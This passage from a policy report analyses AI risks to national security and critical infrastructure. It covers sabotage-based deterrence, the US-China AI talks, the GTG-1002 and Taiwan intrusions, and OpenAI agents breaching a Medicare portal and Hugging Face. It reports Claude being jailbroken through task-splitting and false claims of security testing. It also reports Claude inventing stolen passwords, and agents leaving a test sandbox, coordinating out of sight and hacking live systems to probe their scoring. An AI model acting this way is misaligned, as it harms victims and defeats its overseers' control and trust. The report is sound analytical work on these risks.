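Even recursion may be hard to recognise. A company could let AI systems design, test and improve its next model while one employee approved each stage without reading it. A strict definition would not count this as recursion, because a human takes part, but a foreign intelligence service would see little difference. David Abecassis adds that the step from recursion to superintelligence might take only days or weeks, which would leave too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put this step at months to years, and that transparency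 would let states set earlier limits if progress proved faster.

They also defend some vagueness. American generals have suggested that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, without saying exactly how destructive, and nobody has taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack. This suggests that a vague threat can deter, but there may be other explanations, including the difficulty of the attack. Recursion could also be harder to notice than a national blackout, because it could take place inside a building whose owner denies it.

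Hendrycks and Khoja's two replies about sabotage are in tension. They say that deterrence does not depend on the victim knowing who attacked it, but they also want early sabotage to show a rival that it has crossed a line. If covert sabotage makes a model worse than expected, its developers may blame their own mistake and try again. Sabotage can warn them only if they recognise it and can guess who did it and why, and by then it is no longer very covert.

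### Hidden and protected projects

Sabotage requires a target that spies can find. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Jason Ross Arnold warns that rivals will struggle to observe each other's progress and that a sudden jump in capability could catch them off guard. A huge data centre is hard to hide, but satellite images don't show what it is used for. Developers might also split the work among several smaller sites, and a copy of a finished model stored elsewhere would survive if the building where it was trained were destroyed.

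Better security could make the problem worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers what would happen if leading projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage. Deterrence would then rest entirely on the threat of ballistic missile attacks, which the paper calls dangerously unstable. The middle steps of the five-step ladder would be gone, and a government worried about its rival would have to choose between watching and bombing.

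The measures AI companies use to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing a powerful model, some of which the EU's AI Act requires, could also keep out the foreign saboteurs on whom MAIM relies. A state might ease this conflict by protecting models from theft while letting inspectors see how it uses its chips, but that would first require much of the cooperation that the threat of sabotage is meant to produce.

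Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues raise the related doubt that the threat may not change a state's choice, because the state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged. Abecassis makes a similar point. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a determined rival, because it forces the rival to spend money on protection and may steer it towards less alarming methods. Their reply is fair if the aim is to delay the race, but less convincing if the aim is to stop it, because in the model above a state that expects to score 0 by holding back has little to lose by trying.

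### The temptation to strike early

Rehman and colleagues also warn that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too soon. The same invented scores show how this could happen even if nobody is reckless. When the expected lead is large, a state that waits scores 10 if its rival is harmless and 0 if the rival is secretly racing. Sabotage always stops the project. Nine times in ten it scores 10, but one time in ten it starts a war and scores −30, so its average score is 6.

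Waiting averages 6, the same as attacking, when the state sees a 40 per cent chance that its rival is racing. Above that point the state attacks, though it may still think the rival is probably harmless. If the sabotage is covert and carries only a 2 per cent chance of war, the average for attacking rises to 9.2, and the state attacks when it sees just over an 8 per cent chance that its rival is racing. The milder steps on the ladder do less damage each time but make mistaken attacks far more likely.

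If the chance of war is 25 per cent or more, the average payoff from sabotage is 0 or less, so it is never worth it. A rival that understands this has a reason to threaten violent retaliation for any interference with its data centres. If others believe the threat, its project is safe from sabotage and MAIM fails. If they don't believe it but it was sincere, sabotage leads to war.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information and sudden breakthroughs could cause early or mistaken attacks. They also suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. But they argue that any race for superintelligence carries these dangers, and that clear warnings and shared information would reduce them.

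The defence works for the warnings and the information, which would help two rivals under almost any arrangement, but it works less well for the sabotage. A state that follows the proposal prepares its attacks in advance and expects its rival to do the same, so even malfunctions with ordinary causes will arouse suspicion. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, models treated their opponents' accidents as deliberate aggression. A government that has just lost a year's work to a failed cooling system may make the same mistake.

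Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. Their reply is strongest where a project does aim at dominance. It does not justify sabotaging a project with civilian aims, and the state doing the sabotage would itself decide which kind of project it was attacking.

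### Data centres as targets

Sabotage would put more at risk than a race in which nobody attacks, as the four questions show.

| Question | One state sabotages the other's data centre |
|---|---|
| What does the event harm? | An AI project, perhaps the services that share its computers or power, and peace |
| What part does AI play? | Object of rivalry and target |
| Who intended the harm? | The attacker means to stop the project, and probably hopes to avoid a war |
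| How far does the harm spread? | To everyone who depends on the site or its power supply, and further if the victim retaliates |

The third step on the ladder, an open cyberattack, would connect the two parts of this report's category, national security and critical infrastructure. A power plant that supplies a data centre may also supply a town. Shutting it down to delay a dangerous model would be an attack on critical infrastructure, whatever the motive, and a nearby water utility would face the same emergency as if a criminal gang had attacked the plant. The data centre may also run hospital or banking software on the same site as the AI project.

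Building in remote areas would endanger fewer people in an attack, but it would do little for customers who use the site's services from a distance. A state could also deliberately place civilian services in the same building to make an attack harder to justify. The proposal would therefore need rules on separating the most ambitious AI projects from everything else, and a way for rivals to check that separation.

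### Why safer models would not remove the risk

An AI system that never misbehaves could still alarm a neighboring country. Chin's pathway model traces a path from a race to develop AI, through heightened tension between states, to war, without any AI system malfunctioning. In his simpler example of a second-order effect, automation puts many people out of work. Unemployment is the first-order effect, and the political upheaval that follows is the second-order effect.

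He draws a parallel with the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union did not fight each other directly, but their rivalry made wars in places such as Vietnam and Afghanistan larger and more intense, although those wars often had local causes. An AI race could likewise cause damage far from either competitor's data centres.

Safer models could encourage racing. If better safety reduces the penalty for racing from 4 points to 2, a medium lead produces the same trap as a large one. A state that races alone scores 11, more than the 10 it would score if both held back. If its rival races, it scores 8 by racing too and 5 by holding back. Both states therefore race and score 8, whereas with less safe models they had a reason to hold back and score 10. If they would have raced anyway, better safety raises their scores from 6 to 8.

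Safety research also removes one of the two reasons for sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues give, the fear that a rival will lose control of its system. Hendrycks and Khoja think this prospect would alarm even allies. The other reason remains and may grow, because a sup​erintelligence that reliably obeys its owner is what the owner's enemies have to fear. Developers can't remove that fear by improving their models, so governments have to do it by changing what they expect of each other.

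### What the US-China dialogue has produced

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have already tried to discuss the risk of runaway AI, with mixed results. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Chinese officials at talks in Switzerland in 2024 dismissed American worries as almost theoretical and turned to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that China tends to see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". This is an example of the security dilemma, in which an offer of restraint looks like another way to get ahead if neither side can verify it.

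Interest revived in 2026. In May, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports. The first session took place in September as part of trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. After Xi's visit to the United States later that month, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the two governments would hold another round in November and set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

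The channel was the most practical result. However, the White House did not say when it would start working, which incidents it would cover or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report. In a 10 November speech covered by Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries were establishing. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

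In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to cover serious harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then need to agree on when to notify each other.

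Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons, but its scope is unclear because Bessent referred both to "any military decisions" and to "major" military actions. A promise limited to major actions would leave out many of the smaller steps by which crises escalate.

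No written statement from the talks includes the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi's public remarks were more general. He called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's account, quoted in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

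The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report from 聯合新聞網. By the time of the Shenzhen meeting, the process had produced one session, a plan for a channel and a spoken understanding about military AI. The channel could still prevent a war if it lets one government quickly tell the other that an attack was an accident, but it would not reduce the lead that either side hopes to gain.

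The race continued during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Chinese officials could make a similar argument for catching up. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that the modest results of September may be near the limit of what the two countries' relations allow.

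Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to push rivals towards transparency. The 2026 talks offer a little evidence that shared alarm could do the same with less danger. The Los Angeles Times attributes the renewed interest to both governments' worry about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. But so far the two countries have only talked, and none of the announcements lets either inspect the other's data centres. Inspections of this kind could make restraint worthwhile in the race model, and MAIM would eventually need them too.

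## State-backed intrusions carried out with AI

An espionage campaign had already used the kind of AI hacking abilities that brought American and Chinese officials back to talks in 2026. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that somebody was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

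### What the people did and what the model did

The operators picked the targets themselves. Their software then split each intrusion into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude, none of which was shown the whole campaign. Each job looked like ordinary security work on its own. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, so the operators also claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences.

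Claude mapped the networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. It mostly used open-source security tools, and the group built the software that coordinated them. People approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on the review. People therefore accounted for about 1 to 14 per cent of the time in these examples. That time included the decision to attack, so the estimate of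 Claude's share of the work does not measure how much control people had.

Labour limits how many targets a group can pursue. If an intrusion takes a skilled operator four hours, that operator can carry out two in an eight-hour day. If a model does the work and the operator spends only ten minutes on each intrusion, the number rises to 48. A state that already employs good hackers mainly gains the ability to attack more targets, while a weaker group might gain skills it never had.

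Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means about five, the group got into about one in six of its targets. The victims included major technology companies and government agencies.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to spend time checking its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The errors also make the 80 to 90 per cent estimate harder to interpret, because some of the work it counts was worthless and Anthropic does not say how much.

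### How good is the evidence?

Almost everything known about GTG-1002 comes from Anthropic. The company names no victims and publishes no technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders could use to look for the same intruders. It does not explain how it concluded that the Chinese state was behind the campaign. MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of hacking campaigns, describes the group more cautiously as having a "likely China nexus". Its entry closely follows Anthropic's account, so it provides little independent evidence.

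A sceptic could also point to Anthropic's commercial interest, since it sells the model it describes as doing the work of whole teams of hackers and advises security teams to adopt AI for defence. But the episode reflects poorly on the company's safeguards, and a company inventing a story to promote its product would probably not mention that the model made up passwords.

Anthropic is well placed to know how its customers used Claude, because the model ran on its own servers. It knows much less about who was behind the accounts and what happened inside the victims' networks after the intruders had finished using Claude. Its account of the intruders' methods is therefore more reliable than its account of who they were.

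### The intrusion into Taiwanese government systems

Ten months later, AI agents took part in an attack on Taiwan's government. Dream, an Israeli cybersecurity company, reported in August 2026 that agents had broken into the systems of an unnamed Asian government over four days. The Financial Times identified the target as Taiwan, and a day after Dream's report, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed that it had detected AI-assisted attacks in July (Blanchard and Satter, 2026, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*).

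The figures in the press come from Dream, which recovered 1,395 files that the agents had produced. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarises its findings. The attackers' software ran up to eight agents at once and launched 12 waves of attacks. It compromised 85 government accounts and extracted more than 2,500 personnel records. When the defences blocked one route, the agents searched published security research for another and focused on the most promising option.

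These figures may be exaggerated, because they come from files that the attackers' own agents wrote, and the agents in GTG-1002 exaggerated. However, Dream found that separate agents rechecked each result before the system accepted it. Dream declined to share the data with Reuters. Taiwan's ministry said it had established the scope of the attack, but press reports of its statement give no official count of accounts or records.

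The accounts differ most on whether the agents got into a nuclear safety agency, which is also the point that matters most for critical infrastructure. Lagonsin writes that the operation "moved into" the agency and at least seven energy companies. Blanchard and Satter write that the agents scanned the agency for vulnerabilities, which does not show that anyone got in. Neither account suggests that the agents touched the controls of a reactor or a power station.

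It is also unclear how autonomous the attack was. Kenny Huang, who chairs the Taiwan Network Information Center, considers it the first disclosed case of a fully automated attack on a government, according to *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026), but the ministry described a hybrid of manual work and AI agents. Cris Thomas, a security researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July*, warned against exaggerating the agents' power, since a person still had to choose whom to attack. "Largely automated" probably describes both this case and GTG-1002 better than "fully automated".

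Nobody has shown that a state was behind the Taiwan attack. Dream's analysis of the language in the files pointed to a Chinese-speaking operator, but many people speak Chinese, and an intruder can leave false clues. The company did not link the operation to a government or a known group. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) notes that the ministry did not disclose where the attacks came from.

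| Question | GTG-1002 | Taiwan, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What does the event harm? | The secrets of companies and governments | Government accounts and personnel records |
| What part does AI play? | Weapon | Weapon |
| Who intended the harm? | The operators, whom Anthropic links to the Chinese state | Operators whom nobody has publicly identified |
| How far does the harm spread? | To a handful of about 30 targets, and further if others use the access | To connected agencies, and perhaps to energy companies |

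### Does spying on a critical body count?

In both cases the intruders took information, and no service is known to have stopped. Under the US definition, infrastructure is critical if its loss would be debilitating, and a ministry can keep working after its personnel files are copied. Such a theft is also not a serious and irreversible disruption under the EU's AI Act. States have long spied on each other in peacetime without treating every theft as an attack, so there is a case for reserving the infrastructure label for disruption.

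That case is weaker when the question is about risk rather than damage already done. In the DHS example of a guarded facility, 3 per cent of attempted attacks succeed. If a spy stole the guards' rota and the alarm manual, that might rise to 30 per cent. The risk would then be ten times higher, even though the theft had not interrupted the facility's operations.

The same access can serve both purposes. According to Anthropic, the evidence suggests that GTG-1002 handed lasting access to other teams once it had collected the intelligence it wanted. Dream found that the agents in Taiwan had left a way back into a government web application. The next team's government decides how to use such access, and it may change its mind during a crisis.

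Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day on the island's key infrastructure in 2025, including hospitals and banks. It said that some coincided with military drills and aimed to paralyse the island. A count that large must consist mostly of automated attempts, so it is a poor measure of successful break-ins. But an official who finds an intruder in a power company's network during such a drill cannot safely assume that the intruder is only there to spy.

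A theft from a critical organisation should count as a harm to critical infrastructure only if it gives the intruder something that would make it easier to stop the service, such as lasting access, a map of the network or the passwords of its operators. A spy who copies a bank's marketing plan, for example, has not made its payments any less secure. The 85 compromised accounts in Taiwan and the access that GTG-1002 passed on would plausibly meet this test. The theft of the 2,500 personnel records probably would not, but it still harms national security because a foreign intelligence service can use the records to pick officials to blackmail or deceive.

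GTG-1002 targeted chemical manufacturers, whose sector is classed as critical in the United States but is not among the eleven sectors in the EU's resilience directive. Whether an intrusion at a chemical plant counts as an attack on critical infrastructure could therefore depend on which country the plant is in.

### What tests on simulated networks leave out

Real intrusions are a poor measure of what models can do, because outsiders see only the ones that somebody detects and discloses. Evaluations fill part of this gap. When Anthropic announced the GTG-1002 campaign, it cited evaluations in which models' cyber capabilities had doubled in six months. A real attack needs many steps to succeed in a row, so a doubled score does not imply twice as many successful break-ins.

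The UK's AI Security Institute tests this more directly on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Some of its ranges include industrial control systems, the computers that run pumps, valves and generators. A model has to work out how to move from one machine to the next, so the test measures whether it can sustain a long operation as well as whether it knows about individual flaws.

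Such ranges leave out active defenders, who could greatly reduce an attack's chance of success. As a hypothetical example, suppose an attack has 30 steps and a model completes each one 97 per cent of the time. It would finish the whole attack in 0.97^30, or about 40 per cent, of attempts. If defenders also had a 5 per cent chance of noticing and stopping it at each step, the success rate would fall to about 9 per cent.

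A 9 per cent success rate can be enough for a state if each attempt takes few resources. Against 30 separate targets, it would expect two or three successes, and the chance of at least one is about 93 per cent. These figures assume that detection at one target does not affect the other attempts. That was not true of GTG-1002, because Anthropic banned the accounts behind the whole campaign. An attacker who runs a model on its own computers could not be cut off in this way.

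The tests also lack physical safety systems. At the water treatment plant described earlier, an intruder who takes over the chlorine controller still has to get past a separate sensor that can stop the pumps. On a test range without such a sensor, taking over the controller counts as success. A test could therefore exaggerate the danger to a plant that has the sensor but be quite realistic for one that doesn't.

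The tests can also underestimate the danger. The operators in GTG-1002 checked the model's claims and decided what to do next, so their results came from people and a model working together. A model that gets stuck halfway through a simulated attack might need only a few minutes of help from someone who knows the equipment.

### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June 2026, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning to business leaders. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) predicts that the most capable AI models will exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence within months. It also warns that the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation is shrinking.

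The *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), published by Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD, tells leaders to disconnect systems that do not need to be online, install security updates faster, replace unsupported equipment, limit and check who can log in, and rehearse their response to a break-in. It lists the exposure of sensitive data alongside operational disruption among the risks, so it does not treat espionage as less important.

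A security specialist would find little new in this advice, and the agencies write that the actions "are not new, but are now urgent". They describe no incident and give no figures to support the timeline of months. The statement also creates no duties, so companies can keep delaying the replacement of old equipment.

The Taiwan attack a month later suggests that familiar security advice can still be right. According to Lagonsin, the agents found well-known kinds of weakness, such as passwords based on employee numbers and a login system with no second check, and exploited no undisclosed software flaws. Stronger login controls, which the agencies had just recommended, would have closed several of the routes. Digital Watch's *Taiwan urges stronger defences amid AI-driven cyber threats* reports that Taiwan's own cyber agency had given similar advice about basic defences.

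### One flaw in many public services

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. PHP is a programming language that runs on web servers, and the security company Wiz says that about 70 per cent of websites use it. An attacker who exploited either flaw could run commands on a server without logging in, so good passwords would not have protected it.

The Indian Express' *PHP security alert* (2026) explains why these flaws are worse than a flaw in a single website. They were in PHP itself, so they could expose any site that ran an affected version. A tax office, a hospital and a bakery could all have the same weakness without sharing a supplier or contract. An attack that exploited it everywhere at once would cause a common-cause failure.

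The British government took 32 services offline, largely as a precaution while staff installed the updates, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. The Geek's *ИИ нашёл критические уязвимости в PHP*, a Russian news report, mentions public bodies in Finland and the Netherlands that restricted access to their sites. Taking a website offline is usually better than letting an attacker run commands on it, but people who need the service that day still lose access, as they might in a successful attack.

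#### What part AI played

AI did not create the flaws, some of which are in versions of PHP more than ten years old. Researchers had identified some of the underlying problems in 2024 but judged them too complex to exploit. In early August 2026, the security firm Calif built working attacks using both AI tools and its own experts, under an OpenAI programme for repairing widely used software. Wiz found both flaws independently. According to Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026), Wiz used models from Google and OpenAI to find the flaws, turn them into working attacks and test the repairs.

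AI therefore contributed mainly by turning problems that experts had set aside into a practical danger. People were still needed, and Ryan Austin of Calif cautioned that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts".

The researchers used AI as an inspection tool to protect people, so none of the four roles of AI (weapon, target, faulty component and object of rivalry) fits this case well. Attackers may also have used AI to write their own versions of the attack, but the published accounts do not establish this.

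#### Attempts and successes

Observers gave different accounts of how serious the attacks were. Cloudflare, which protects websites from malicious traffic, saw tens of thousands of attempts in the first 45 minutes after disclosure and later millions. Amazon said attackers were broadly exploiting the flaw. The PHP Foundation, however, said it had seen no successful exploitation, and Austin thought exploitation did not yet look widespread. IBTimes UK's *Millions of Websites Could Be at Risk* (2026) points out that such statements may cover different periods. The word "exploitation" may also mean different things in them, since a firewall that blocks a million requests records a million attempts and no break-ins.

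Some attempts began before the announcement, and Amazon did not know how the attackers had learned of the flaws. Somebody may have leaked them. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* describes how, over two months, OpenAI and its partners had brought in software maintainers, cloud companies and government agencies, including the White House and CISA. Bringing in each group improved the preparations but also made a leak more likely. Hostile researchers may instead have found the flaws on their own, since Wiz did.

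### Does faster discovery favour the attacker?

Defenders and attackers can use the same models to search for flaws, but defenders also have to repair the flaws they find. The table uses invented numbers to show how long three organisations remain exposed after a flaw is announced. Each organisation's exposure is the time it takes to install the repair minus the time attackers need to build a working attack.

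| Organisation | Time to install the repair | Exposure if attackers need 30 days | Exposure if attackers need 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 1 day | None | None |
| Hospital | 14 days | None | 12 days |
| Water utility | 90 days | 60 days | 88 days |

Faster attackers change the hospital's position most. The shop is safe in both cases, and the utility was already in trouble. The hospital's two-week routine used to be good enough but becomes inadequate, even though the hospital has changed nothing. An organisation in this position may not notice, because its own record of installing updates on time looks as good as ever.

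The hospital cannot rush an update, because it may first have to test it against equipment that people's lives depend on. The Five Eyes statement identifies operational systems with long update cycles as especially at risk from delays. Some systems will not get a repair at all. The PHP flaws affect versions as old as 5.4, but the October updates covered only versions 8.2 to 8.5, so the owner of an older system had to upgrade, find a supplier willing to repair it or take it offline.

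With PHP, so many attempts came in the first hour that even the online shop would have been too slow. It helped that Cloudflare's firewall had begun blocking known forms of the attack about nine hours before the announcement, including for non-paying customers. Defenders had this head start because researchers had reported the flaws instead of selling or using them. Early access to models under Executive Order 14409 is meant to give defenders a similar head start.

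The protection was incomplete, though. Two days after the announcement, the PHP developers disclosed a related flaw that affected even fully updated systems. A website firewall also does little to protect a chlorine controller, and disconnecting the controller from the internet would work better.

In the long run, defenders could benefit more than attackers. Jake Williams, a security expert at the consultancy Hunter Strategy, expects more old bugs to surface but says that "there's only so much of this low-hanging fruit". Each patch removes a flaw for every attacker, as long as people install the patch and programmers do not add new flaws faster than researchers find them. Critical systems will benefit last, because their owners keep old equipment in service for decades.

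OpenAI has committed a billion dollars in subsidised access to its security tools for organisations with limited resources. A small utility could use these tools to search its own network for weaknesses before an intruder does. In Taiwan, such a search might have found the guessable passwords. Fixing them required a new password rule and someone with the authority to enforce it, but no software update.

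## AI agents that entered government and company systems without orders

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent broke into an Australian government server that nobody had told it to attack, unlike in the GTG-1002 and Taiwan intrusions, where people chose the victims. OpenAI was running the agent in an internal test and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme.

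Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says the breach could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the fullest timeline, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

| Date (2026, Australian time) | Event |
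|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident while reviewing billions of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, tell the intelligence agency ASD and take the portal offline |
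| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public |
| October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary inquiry |
| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations from a rapid review |

The portal stayed online for 88 days after the break-in. For the first 54 days, OpenAI may not have known what its agent had done. OpenAI took another 29 days to send the email, and Services Australia took the portal offline five days later. A law requiring companies to report incidents within three days would have brought the email forward by at least 26 days, but it would not have shortened the first 54 days.

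OpenAI said it had spent the time before the email "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. At the October hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, conceded that the company should have told those affected much sooner, even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have become known without the email.

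Services Australia's five days also look slow by the government's own measure. Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs, said the time between detecting a flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The portal was still online 135 hours after OpenAI's email arrived.

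### Which files the agent reached

The most specific account is an email from OpenAI that ABC News later obtained. In it, OpenAI said the model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or kept a way to get back in. OpenAI later said the information the model accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names.

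A ministerial briefing of 18 September went further, stating there was no evidence that "data were accessed, altered or deleted". Read literally, this contradicts the email, since the agent had read internal files. The assurance about patients is more credible, because the portal holds only aggregate statistics and is separate from the Medicare system.

The government's first account of the other websites was also too reassuring. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the agent's visits to three of them "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. One was the Institute of Health and Welfare's site, where the agent had tried to get non-public data. By October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites.

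Some specialists doubted that the agent had hacked anything. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, found that archived versions of the portal's code directed visitors to an address that required no login, so the agent may just have followed that direction. Albanese had said that the agent's requests had been repeatedly blocked, but neither he nor OpenAI had released the agent's activity logs.

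The email, which was not yet public, makes the innocent explanation less likely, because following a link does not normally let a visitor run commands or create files on a server. But the missing login could still matter in court, because it is harder to prove that somebody knowingly broke through a barrier when part of it was missing.

### The Hugging Face breach

Three weeks after the Medicare break-in, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents had left the closed environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities, and they reached Hugging Face's live systems.

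METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

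In both cases, the agents were apparently seeking something connected with their assignment, a statistic in one and a score in the other. This complicates planning for defenders, who usually start by working out who would want to attack them. Few foreign intelligence services would bother with a portal of aggregate health statistics, but an agent might attack it just to find the answer to a question.

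Unlike Services Australia, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI then began the review of past agent activity that uncovered the Medicare breach. It also paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

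By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It was spending more than 500,000 US dollars a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for further incidents. Few smaller developers could afford such a search, so the number of known incidents depends partly on which developers can pay for one.

| Question | Medicare portal, June 2026 | Hugging Face, July 2026 |
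|---|---|---|
| What does the event harm? | The security of a government server and some non-public files | The security of a company that many AI developers rely on |
| What part does AI play? | An intruder that nobody sent | Several hundred intruders that nobody sent |
| Who intended the harm? | Nobody | Nobody |
| How far does the harm spread? | No further in the government's network, on the evidence so far | To live systems, and potentially to the platform's users |

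The second answer does not fit any of the four roles AI played in earlier cases. A weapon needs somebody to use it, and a component can fail only in a system that relies on it. The Medicare portal did not rely on OpenAI's agent. An intrusion that nobody ordered needs its own role because the remedies are different. There is nobody to deter, and the victim cannot remove the faulty agent because somebody else owns it.

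The Medicare breach did little harm to critical infrastructure. Published accounts don't suggest that the agent gained anything that would make it easier to stop payments or treatment. The breach is better evidence of vulnerability than of harm, since a hostile intruder could have used the same flaw. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that within a week of the disclosure, Australia told its departments to urgently review the security of their outdated systems.

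### Four possible labels

*Misuse* is the least accurate description of either case, because it requires a person who meant to cause the harm. OpenAI may have been careless when it deliberately gave internet access to an agent without the usual safeguards of its public models, but that would be misuse only if it had intended the harm.

*Malfunction* fits better, since OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend". But the word still implies that something broke, and the Medicare agent was good at finding information and went too far to get it. The agent might even have scored well on a reliability test.

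The term *loss of control* fits the agents' disregard for limits, and politicians have used similar language. Albanese said the Medicare agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". Assistant minister Andrew Charlton has named misalignment, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, as the most important frontier risk. But the Medicare agent did not retain access to the server, and there is no sign that it resisted its operators. Its behaviour is closer to the "unauthorised agent actions" in Good Ancestors' survey than to a laboratory losing control of a model. The hundreds of agents that coordinated on an unapproved board are a better example of lost control, although OpenAI did contain them.

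The fourth label, *national-security incident*, depends on what the intruder entered, not why. *Australia's AI complacency*, an opinion piece from Strategic Analysis Australia, takes this view of an OpenAI breakout that appears to be the Hugging Face one. It argues that AI is weakening the national cyber agency's ability to steal secrets and protect Australia's own. This view is persuasive because a defender has to fix the same vulnerability whoever exploited it, but it is less persuasive as a guide to blame.

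The table shows roughly how the response would change with the label under present arrangements.

| Label | Who investigates? | Who must report? | Does criminal law apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Police | Depends on the victim's legal duties | Yes, to the person who used the agent |
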